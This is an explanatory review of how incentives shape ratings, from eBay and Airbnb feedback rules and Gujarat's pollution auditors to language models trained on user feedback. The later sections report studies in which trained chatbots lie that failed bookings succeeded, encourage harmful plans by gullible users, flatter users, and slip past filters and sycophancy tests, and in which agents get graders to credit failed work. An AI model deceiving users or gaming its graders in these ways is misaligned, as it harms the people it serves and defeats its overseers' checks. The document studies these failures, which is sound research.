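Hui and colleagues criticise Klein and colleagues for following sellers who were already active a year before the ban, since established sellers are less likely to leave. They also argue that buyers can benefit even if a bad seller doesn't leave, because many professional sellers give up their business but still sell the occasional old phone. Klein and colleagues did look for a fall in sellers' activity and found none. But when Hui and colleagues applied their own method to the earlier study's data, they attributed 48 to 58% of the improvement to shifts in trade, so much of the disagreement is about what to count.

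Neither study had a group of sellers who stayed under the old rule. eBay also shortened the period for leaving ratings from 90 to 60 days at about the same time, and other changes to the site may have affected sales. The improvement is fairly certain, because anonymous stars and formal disputes both point to it. It is much less certain how much of it came from sellers behaving better and how much from bad sellers leaving.

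### Letting people withdraw bad ratings

Until 2008, eBay let a buyer and seller withdraw their ratings by agreement, to give sellers a reason to fix problems after a complaint. An adviser on an e-commerce website recommended that sellers retaliate first, because a negative rating would give them leverage to negotiate a withdrawal.

*Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that some eBay sellers behaved as if they had followed this advice. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who left no rating, but their requests were no more likely to succeed. Sellers who retaliate may be worse at negotiating, or their buyers may have better reasons to be angry, so we can't tell from these records how the option to withdraw affected the market.

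The researchers therefore set up another laboratory market, with 248 participants. The buyer decided whether to pay 100 points, and the seller decided what quality to deliver. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller one point and was worth three to the buyer. The two then simultaneously gave each other a positive or negative rating, after which the buyer had a second chance to pay and the seller a second chance to improve the quality. In some sessions, they could then agree to withdraw their ratings, which turned both positive.

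The option to withdraw ratings gives even a decent trader a reason to protect itself by giving a bad one, regardless of how the other side behaved. A seller who has received a bad rating but given a good one must persuade the buyer to withdraw the bad rating, perhaps by improving the goods. If both have given bad ratings, they can clear their records by agreeing to withdraw them, without either having to fix anything.

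| | No withdrawal | Withdrawal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid at the first opportunity | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality at the first opportunity | 43% | 33% |
| Sales in which both sides gave bad ratings | 14% | 47% |
| Sales in which both ratings were good in the end | 64% | 67% |
| Sellers of less than 40% quality who ended with a good rating | 2% | 48% |

The two markets had almost the same share of mutual praise (fourth row), so anyone who looked only at the published ratings would miss how different they were. In the market with withdrawal, nearly half of the worst sellers ended up with a good rating (last row), so later buyers got no warning from those ratings. Second chances made up for part of the lost quality, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

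Buyers who had paid at first usually refused to withdraw a bad rating until the seller improved the goods, even though refusing left a bad rating on their own record. Buyers who had not paid were much more willing to withdraw a bad rating if the seller withdrew one in return. The refusals by buyers who had paid limited the damage, and may explain why retaliation did not help sellers get bad ratings withdrawn on eBay.

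Withdrawal did much less harm when only buyers could rate. Buyers gave more bad ratings at first, on 69% of sales instead of 29%, because they could use a bad rating to demand better quality and withdraw it later without penalty. Sellers who received a bad rating improved the quality 72% of the time, and Bolton and colleagues found no sign that the final ratings had become less informative. A chatbot user who replaces a thumbs-down with a thumbs-up after a corrected answer is in a similar position, because the chatbot cannot rate the user in return. But training on the initial ratings would produce quite different results from training on the final ones.

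### Why hiding ratings leaves sympathy

Hiding a rating removes only some of the reasons to withhold a complaint. The buyer of the broken lamp, who valued honesty at 3, kept silent mainly because she feared retaliation. If double-blind rating makes retaliation impossible, only her dislike of hurting the seller remains. She would complain if that dislike were 0.5, but at 3.5 it would outweigh honesty and keep her silent under either rule.

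People may be particularly lenient when they can't tell whether the other person is to blame, for example when a parcel arrives late and either the seller or the post could be at fault. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, in *Engineering cooperation*, cite evidence that this uncertainty leads traders to give kinder ratings, and note that managers are similarly lenient when they evaluate employees. Such leniency helps explain why ratings in the online labour marketplace kept rising under a double-blind rule, and why employers gave higher private ratings once the marketplace began publishing the averages.

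A platform can make honest ratings less hurtful by changing what the ratings mean. In a randomised trial on an online labour market, Garg and Johari (2021, *Designing Informative Rating Systems*) added a question about the freelancer to the employers' feedback form and varied its wording. Some employers answered on an ordinary numerical scale, while others chose between phrases, including ones that compared the freelancer with previous hires.

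The ratings were much less inflated when the scale used specific phrases and had several grades of praise. Calling a freelancer the best they had ever hired would be a more obvious lie for an employer who found the work merely acceptable than clicking on five stars. A lower grade is also easier to give if its wording is still complimentary. The trial shows that inflation depends partly on the scale, but the question was new. If workers' pay depended on the answers for years, "the best" might gradually come to mean no more than five stars does now.

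Specific wording can also help keep rating standards steady. eBay attached a description to each star level, so four stars for delivery meant the seller had sent the item "quickly". Klein and colleagues relied partly on these descriptions when they assumed that buyers used the stars the same way before and after the ban.

### Auditors paid by someone else

The most extensive rule change involved raters whose income depended on the firms they rated. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing a customer.

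*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. Factories in one group continued to hire their own auditors. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their reports matched these repeat measurements.

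Under the old system, auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit suspiciously often. For particulates, tiny airborne particles that damage the lungs, they reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not simply come from better auditors.

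The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. The trial randomly assigned the raters' incentives, then measured how these affected the ratings and, in turn, the behaviour of the rated factories.

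The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the factories received them all together. Random assignment stopped factories from rewarding a friendly auditor with more work, and central payment stopped them from withholding the fee. Neither would stop a lazy auditor from inventing numbers, but the repeat measurements dealt with that.

Some of these rules are easier than others to copy in other rating systems. An AI company that chooses and pays the outside evaluators of its own model is in much the same position as Gujarat's factories once were, and it could let someone else choose and pay the evaluators. Repeat measurements only work when a second person can establish the right answer, which is possible for an engineer measuring a chimney again but not for someone checking how disappointed a buyer was.

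### The size of the effects and the loss of ratings

| Change of rule | Ratings | Behaviour | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind, laboratory | Critical ratings about 8 points more common at equal quality | Efficiency up 16%, possibly by chance | Buyers from 80% to 68%, sellers from 60% to 34% |
| One-sided addition, laboratory | Critical ratings about 8 points more common at equal quality | Efficiency up 27% | Little change |
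| Double-blind, RentACoder | Correlation from 0.62 to 0.21 | Not measured | Programmers received fewer ratings, customers slightly more |
| Double-blind, Airbnb | Slightly lower | No sign of better selection of hosts | More reviews |
| No critical ratings by sellers, eBay | Buyers' negative ratings down 50% | Stars up 0.058, disputes down 17% | Buyers from 68% to 62%, sellers from 70% to 78% |
| New audit rules, Gujarat | False reports of compliance down about 80% | Pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Audits compulsory |

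Sellers' star averages on eBay had a standard deviation of 0.19 shortly after the ban, so a rise of 0.058 is about 0.3 standard deviations. The fall in pollution in Gujarat was similar when measured in standard deviations. This doesn't show which change did more good, because the eBay figure is relative to how much sellers differ in pleasing their customers, and the Gujarat figure is relative to how much factories differ in what they emit. The Gujarat result is also better evidence of cause and effect, because eBay changed its rule for everyone, leaving no sellers under the old rule for comparison.

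The effect on honesty was much larger in Gujarat than on Airbnb. A rule that removes pressure on raters can change ratings only as much as that pressure was distorting them. In Gujarat, more than half the factories were breaking the limit but few reports showed it, so most auditors had been concealing something. Most Airbnb guests seem to have enjoyed their stay, so even a perfectly honest system would have produced mostly good reviews. The auditors also risked their income, while guests risked only a bad review.

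Changes that protect raters can also remove their reasons to rate. Once eBay allowed sellers to give buyers only positive ratings, a seller's promise to return a positive rating lost its value. Sellers also began to rate first in 51% of sales, up from 29%, so buyers no longer needed to rate in order to receive a rating. In the laboratory's double-blind market, nobody could prompt the other person to rate by rating first, and fewer buyers left ratings than in the open market. But those ratings were more candid, and the resulting scores predicted quality better.

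Airbnb gained reviews because its rule gave people a new reason to write them. A guest who knew that the host had written a review had to submit one too to read it right away. The students in Cologne did not have this reason, since they learned the other person's rating at the end of the round whether or not they had rated. The effect of double-blind rating on participation therefore depends on details such as what a platform tells people while a review is hidden.

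The lost ratings are unlikely to be a random sample. Hui and colleagues found that buyers who neither left a rating nor complained to eBay were the least likely to buy there again, which suggests that many of them were unhappy. A fall in participation from 68% to 62% enlarges this group. If eBay had judged its ban only by the remaining ratings, it might have overestimated how satisfied its buyers had become.

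## Training experiments with human and simulated raters

Researchers have to train a language model and compare its behaviour before and after to see what it learns from ratings. They need separate evidence for three claims: that raters reward flattery or deceit, that training on their ratings makes a model flatter or deceive more, and that training leads the model to direct this behaviour at the people who reward it.

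Interest in these claims grew out of studies of sycophancy. According to Williams et al., Perez et al. (2022) and Sharma et al. (2023) found that language models tend to confirm what users already believe, and offered some evidence that RLHF contributes. It remained unclear how much of this tendency came from RLHF and how much from pretraining. Williams et al. therefore started with a chatbot that mostly behaved well and trained it on simulated user feedback.

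### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-up

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round it talked to simulated users. Another copy of the same model usually played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these conversations with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

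Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation. In the therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them in giving in. After training, the chatbot gave that support, sometimes with practical tips. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicine from her pharmacy, it called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid notice.

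In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the user wanted to go, or kept asking for details as if the tool had not failed.

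The advice setting came closest to changing the rater. Users were undecided about something risky, such as trying online bingo. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In the fourth setting, users asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions. The chatbot often agreed with them even before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with the most extreme views.

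These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more pronounced. That surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO doesn't search for new strategies. The chatbot had to produce a slightly more encouraging reply by chance before training could reinforce it, and its safety training made such replies rare. Some of what it learned also carried over to other tasks, with a chatbot trained only in the advice setting consistently lying about bookings.

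### Singling out gameable users

Every user in those runs was gameable, which is unlikely among people who seek therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and other users. Each conversation began with notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier sessions. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

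Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice. It gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for the character traits that made one of them gameable. As expected, this targeting earns better ratings than treating all users alike.

The way the experiment chose its examples may have given gameable users more influence. Only one conversation in sixteen, or 6.25%, counted as a thumbs-up. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, and the researchers ranked all the conversations together, as their published algorithm describes, the 2% of users who were gameable could have supplied almost a third of the good examples. People rarely leave hearts or thumbs on real products either, so enthusiastic users may also have disproportionate influence there.

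The notes made gameable users easy to recognise, so the researchers tried other clues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because being warned that a user was gullible made it more careful at first. In another version, there were no notes and the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did so easily after two.

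In the hardest version, both groups opened their conversations identically, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. If only 2% of users were gameable, the same rates would produce about 13 harmful conversations with other users for every one with a gameable user. Training would probably change these rates, since the other users would give bad ratings, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users. Still, precise targeting of a 2% minority has been shown only where the chatbot had informative notes about each user.

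Questioning the chatbot did little to reveal its harmful behaviour. When asked, a trained chatbot said that recommending drugs could never be excusable, yet it recommended them to gameable users. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

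### Remedies and tests that fell short

As a remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed two public collections of safety data into every round of the chatbot's training. These examples of safe behaviour made up as much as 75% of the training data, but the chatbot's behaviour in therapy conversations improved only a little.

The researchers also tried using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. Some filters followed a general instruction to look for harm, some followed a written list of principles, and others scored harm on a five-point scale and rejected anything above two. Another variant used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant worked best in every setting.

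With a filter in place, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let this subtler steering through, even though it had access to the failed bookings and the researchers had told it that hiding errors from users was deceptive.

Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and political conversations. The filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that passed. A more accurate filter might catch more of the steering in the booking conversations. It would help less with the therapy chatbot, because the examples that remained there already looked mostly harmless.

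Standard tests gave little sign of the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots for toxic language and ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. Scores often barely changed, even when every training user had been gameable, and with 2% gameable users they matched the original model's. One of the sycophancy tests asks quiz questions and checks whether the model changes its answer when the user suggests another. It includes no gullible gamblers, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour the chatbots had learned to show such people. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harm. A developer can look for the problem by having another model read conversations like those used in training, but an outside evaluator who lacks those conversations may not know where to look.

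Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, though the researchers had spent less effort tuning the method for them. Even the largest of these is much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots in 2026. Lengthening the planning horizon to as many as ten steps made training unstable and didn't significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps.

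### How much depends on the simulation

A sceptic could say that the chatbot learned to give bad advice only because the researchers told the simulated users to reward it. The simulation also made this result more likely, because its booking tools always failed and its users reliably enjoyed acting on bad impulses, which isn't true of real tools or people.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. Only a small minority of real users would have to give this kind of feedback for a model to learn to exploit them. Some users give it because they like validation, others because they rate an answer before its harm appears or can't see what the chatbot did. The last reason doesn't require a gullible user, since almost anyone would thank an assistant for booking a flight if they didn't know the booking had failed.

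This reply shows convincingly that harm is possible, but not how large it is likely to be. A model's gain from targeting depends on how strongly gameable users reward bad advice and how severely others punish it, and the simulation sets both. Williams and colleagues say that testing this by repeatedly deploying such models would be very expensive and might be unethical. As support, they instead cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study with real evaluators. They argue that the study probably understates the danger, because a model has more information about its users than about an annotator.

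### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

The researchers used substitutes for human judgment as the training signal. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests, because they had found in a pilot study that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

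Real people then judged the outputs without knowing whether each was produced before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
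| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the programming task, approval and evaluators' errors rose by almost the same amount, as they would if nearly all the extra approvals had gone to faulty programs. In the first reading task, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

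Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. The programmers also spent slightly longer on these outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people much less often.

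Two years later, the evidence for the reading task looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories. The model in training therefore had no way to learn the right answers, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. In reruns, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

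Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain why the model learned so little, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on something else the researchers changed, perhaps the older model.

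Wen's team defends the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument has some merit, since few people can read several thousand words in three minutes. But it describes a rater who can't check the answer, whereas the original paper presented its results as a consequence of standard training.

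In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward model. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these two flaws explained most of the effect on that task.

The experiment still supports a narrower finding, that a model can learn to produce errors real people accept more often when its training signal can't distinguish truth from plausibility. It is no longer good evidence of how often well-built RLHF does this. It also gives less support to Williams and colleagues' use of simulated users than they had hoped, for reasons that Carroll, a co-author of their study, helped to show in the critique. He and his co-authors on the critique still regard the incentive to mislead as real,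 and note that training on user feedback has already caused such problems in products.

### Do real people reward flattery?

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some people reward harmful validation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder version of this assumption with real people. It used posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. When readers had judged the writer to be at fault, responses from 11 leading AI models contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases on average.

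In one experiment, 804 participants read such a dilemma from the writer's point of view, followed by an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had made the chatbot either about as sycophantic as commercial models or not sycophantic.

Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. They rated quality right after the exchange, much as users do when they give a thumbs-up, before they could find out whether the advice had helped to mend the relationship.

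The responses also changed how people judged their own conduct. On a seven-point scale, people who had discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than other participants rated themselves, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Among people who read a hypothetical dilemma, the first effect was about twice as large and the second about three times as large. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and again find that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

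Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters favour agreement more strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves. Cheng and colleagues' results give this little support, since the 9% advantage was the same for other people's dilemmas as for the participants' own. The test is imperfect, because the researchers asked participants reading other people's dilemmas to imagine themselves as the writer, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

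The preference also wasn't confined to especially gullible people. Accounting for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made almost no difference to the effects on their judgment. If mild validation pleases most people, a model can get higher ratings by validating everyone, without targeting particular users. The small gameable minority described by Williams and colleagues better fits users who would reward more extreme behaviour, such as encouragement to steal.

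*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions by users who noticed sycophancy, stopped having personal conversations with chatbots, and now use them only for practical tasks. Bad ratings from these users should discourage sycophancy, but they no longer rate personal conversations because they no longer have them. The remaining ratings of those conversations come increasingly from people who don't mind sycophancy.

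### When a model cannot tell its users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a chatbot that wasn't told which users wanted flattery. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, in which the reward is a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation. In the standard version of this method, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

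The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with the share of validation-seekers set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They tested each version on 1,000 forum posts. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in half of the posts and not at fault in the other half. An answer counted as an endorsement if it told the writer they weren't in the wrong and mentioned no fault of theirs.

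Without validation-seekers, the chatbot still endorsed about 34% of at-fault writers after training. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised that rate by three to four percentage points, as the chatbot became more willing to endorse everyone.

More endorsement of at-fault writers could mean that the chatbot had become worse at recognising fault, or that it recognised fault equally well but set a lower standard for approval. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with signal-detection theory. Let H be the share of cleared writers whom the chatbot endorses, F the share of at-fault writers whom it endorses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

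d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where d′ measures how well endorsements distinguish the two groups, and a lower c means a greater readiness to endorse. Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12. Put back into the equations, these changes imply that the chatbot would endorse about 79% of cleared writers and 50% of those at fault. It still treated the two groups differently, but half of the people at fault would now hear that they had done nothing wrong.

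Asking the chatbot for honesty only slightly reduced the effect of training. Training increased endorsement of at-fault writers by 11 points when they asked to be told directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask. Because other users had rewarded unearned approval, the chatbot gave more of it even to people who wanted criticism.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions in which each user's goal was stated. These chatbots endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault, and endorsed other users who were at fault less often than before training. So the targeting that Williams and colleagues found also appeared with a different model and training method, but only when users' goals were stated.

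The two studies do not establish how small a clue a chatbot needs to target particular users. A favourite colour was enough for Williams and colleagues' chatbot, whereas a meaningless label marking the type of user did not lead to targeting in a single run by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from that run because its training had also developed differently in other respects. Guesses about users' goals based on their opening messages were right only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Products that remember earlier conversations have more information about their users.

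Zhang and colleagues tested several other explanations. The effect remained when a separate AI model rated the whole conversation without knowing what the user wanted, perhaps because it could still see how the user reacted. Among versions that had moved equally far from the original model, those trained with more validation-seekers endorsed more, so the amount of training alone doesn't explain the result. A Llama model showed a similar increase, but one of its runs without validation-seekers also rose by six points, so the mix of users may not explain the whole increase.

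Standard sycophancy tests again missed most of the change. Scores for the trained Qwen models stayed within about four points of the original model's, while their rate of endorsing at-fault writers rose by 6 to 25 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested six empathetic chatbots that other researchers had released. Five were more likely than the models they started from to endorse at-fault writers who asked for honesty, and in one the rate rose from 30% to 64%. These chatbots differed from their starting models in data, rewards and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show that validation-seeking users caused the increase. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular chatbots would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

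### The steps that still need real users

| Study | Source of the training signal | Raters reward it | Training increases it | Training targets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | No training | Yes, real people | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models and simple tests | Yes, real people accept more wrong outputs | Yes, but the reading results are in doubt | Not tested |
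| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Assumed | Yes | Yes, given clues about users |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated users | Assumed | Yes | Yes if goals are stated, otherwise endorsement rises for all |

None of these four studies trained a model on ratings from real users and then had those users rate it again. In its experiment with heart emojis, Meta did train a chatbot on real users' reactions, but the researchers didn't report whether it treated some users worse than others.

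It is also unknown how well a model can recognise gameable people from ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, with traits written by a language model to mark them as gullible or independent. Real people are less consistent. Someone who resists flattery about work may welcome it after a break-up, so a model would have to recognise when someone is susceptible, as well as who is.

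There is even less evidence that raters change over time. Cheng and colleagues showed that one conversation can make people more certain they were right, but they did not show that it makes people want more flattery the next time or rate candid answers lower. Researchers could test this by assigning people to a sycophantic or a candid chatbot for several weeks and then having both groups rate the same answers.

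Companies that retrain on user feedback could look for targeting without exposing anyone to a deliberately harmful model. They could compare two versions already in use, check whether the newer one's extra thumbs-up came from users in general or from a small group, and then read a sample of that group's conversations.

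## Experiments in which an AI system is the grader

Most of the training experiments used a model to imitate a human rater, but in many real training pipelines the rater is itself a model.

### What changes when the rater is a model

An AI grader can score thousands of answers to a question in an afternoon, while a paid annotator might see the question only once. This gives a system many chances to find an answer that scores higher than it should. If a grader wrongly passes bad answers one time in five, at random, a system that submits ten bad answers and needs only one pass will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

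Asking the same grader again also corrects fewer mistakes than asking another person. If the errors in n ratings each have standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average rating has standard deviation

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 25 people err independently, ρ is 0 and the standard error of their average rating is 0.2σ. If one model gives all 25 ratings and ρ is 0.8, the standard error is 0.9σ, and a thousand more ratings would hardly reduce it.

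An AI grader's errors vary somewhat from one run to the next. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged automated comparison between two closely matched models changed 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts, but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Switching to another grader moved it by up to four points. Much of the error on a single answer is therefore random and averages out, but each grader also has a bias that rerunning it won't remove.

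That bias is most harmful when the grader is a copy of the model it grades, because the two are likely to share it.

### A model that revises against its own grades

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one model both revise and grade essays. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. The same model, given different instructions, then rewrote the essay, and it did this five times for each one. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but few later studies have compared a self-grading loop with human judgment so carefully.

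The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score every version by the same rubric. Three of them read each essay, and nobody read two versions of the same one. A separate copy of the model also scored each essay without seeing the earlier versions or the feedback.

With GPT-3.5, the grader and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. In later rounds, the grader's scores rose and then levelled off far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The separate copy's scores stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 was thus reasonably accurate when scoring a single essay, and became inaccurate only after taking part in the revisions.

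In one published example, small changes were enough to raise the score of an essay by a student who led a choral speaking team. The grader's average over five criteria was 5.8 for the original, 7.6 for the first rewrite and 8.6 for the second. The second rewrite changed a few words, such as "heavy" rain to "torrential", and added a two-sentence moral after the joke that had ended the essay. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the grader lowered its average to 8.0.

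Pan and colleagues suspected that the shared conversation led both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. To test this, they let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the grader's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role still saw three rounds. With only 23 essays in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

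Grammar was the only criterion on which GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores kept rising together, perhaps because its rules are clear enough for both author and grader to apply correctly. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but the human scores kept improving in the later rounds, so its revisions seem to have helped.

The loop did not change any model's weights, so it damaged only the essays. A developer who trained the next model on the final essays and their scores would pass the grader's mistakes on to that model.

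### Graders that favour related models

A grader may prefer its own style even in text it has never seen before. Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that models rank model-written answers above human-written ones more often than people do, but they also cite an earlier study that found only limited evidence of models preferring their own answers.

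An AI grader can also favor a model other than itself. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and the student may pick up habits that its teacher then rewards as a grader. Researchers call this preference leakage. It is easy to overlook because the two models can have different names and makers. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so it is related to models from two companies.

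A high grade for a related model isn't proof of favouritism, because the related model may simply be better. One needs a second judgment of the same answers, from people or from a test with known solutions:

favouritism = (grader's score for the related model − grader's score for the other) − (reference score for the related model − reference score for the other).

If a grader gives a related model 8.0 and another model 7.0, while people give them 7.5 and 7.0, half a point of the grader's preference is unexplained.

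*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) contains a hint of such favouritism, though it was designed to study something else. Qwen2.5-72B wrote safe answers to two sets of prompts, and several models, including Qwen2.5-72B itself, then classified answers as safe or unsafe. Qwen called 10% of its own answers unsafe in one set and 2% in the other, whereas DeepSeek-V3 called 14% and 6% of them unsafe. But Qwen was about as strict as DeepSeek-V3 with subtly harmful answers that another model had written, and stricter with overtly harmful ones, so it wasn't a lenient grader in general.

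The difference is 12 answers out of 300, which could be chance. The answers were also meant to be safe, so Qwen's verdicts may have been more accurate.

### Crediting failed work

An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually finishes with an account of what it did. A grader that relies on this account may pass work that failed, an error known as over-crediting. *OSReward* (2026) tested graders of agents that operate a computer, where the evidence includes screenshots. Overall, the graders wrongly accepted three failed runs for every successful run they wrongly rejected. For the strongest graders, the ratio was about two to one. The graders relied far more on the agent's own narrative than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass failed runs in which the agent ended by claiming success.

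Wen and colleagues found that good presentation sways people too, so replacing them with a model doesn't remove this distortion. A fixed grader also gives training a steadier target.

Park and Choi measured how over-crediting affects an agent that works in cycles, proposing a change in each one and keeping it if an evaluator accepts it. The agent tried to improve results among simulated users whom it couldn't inspect. It reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent's own judgment decided whether to keep a change, the loop accepted every change and finished 19% below the best version it had reached.

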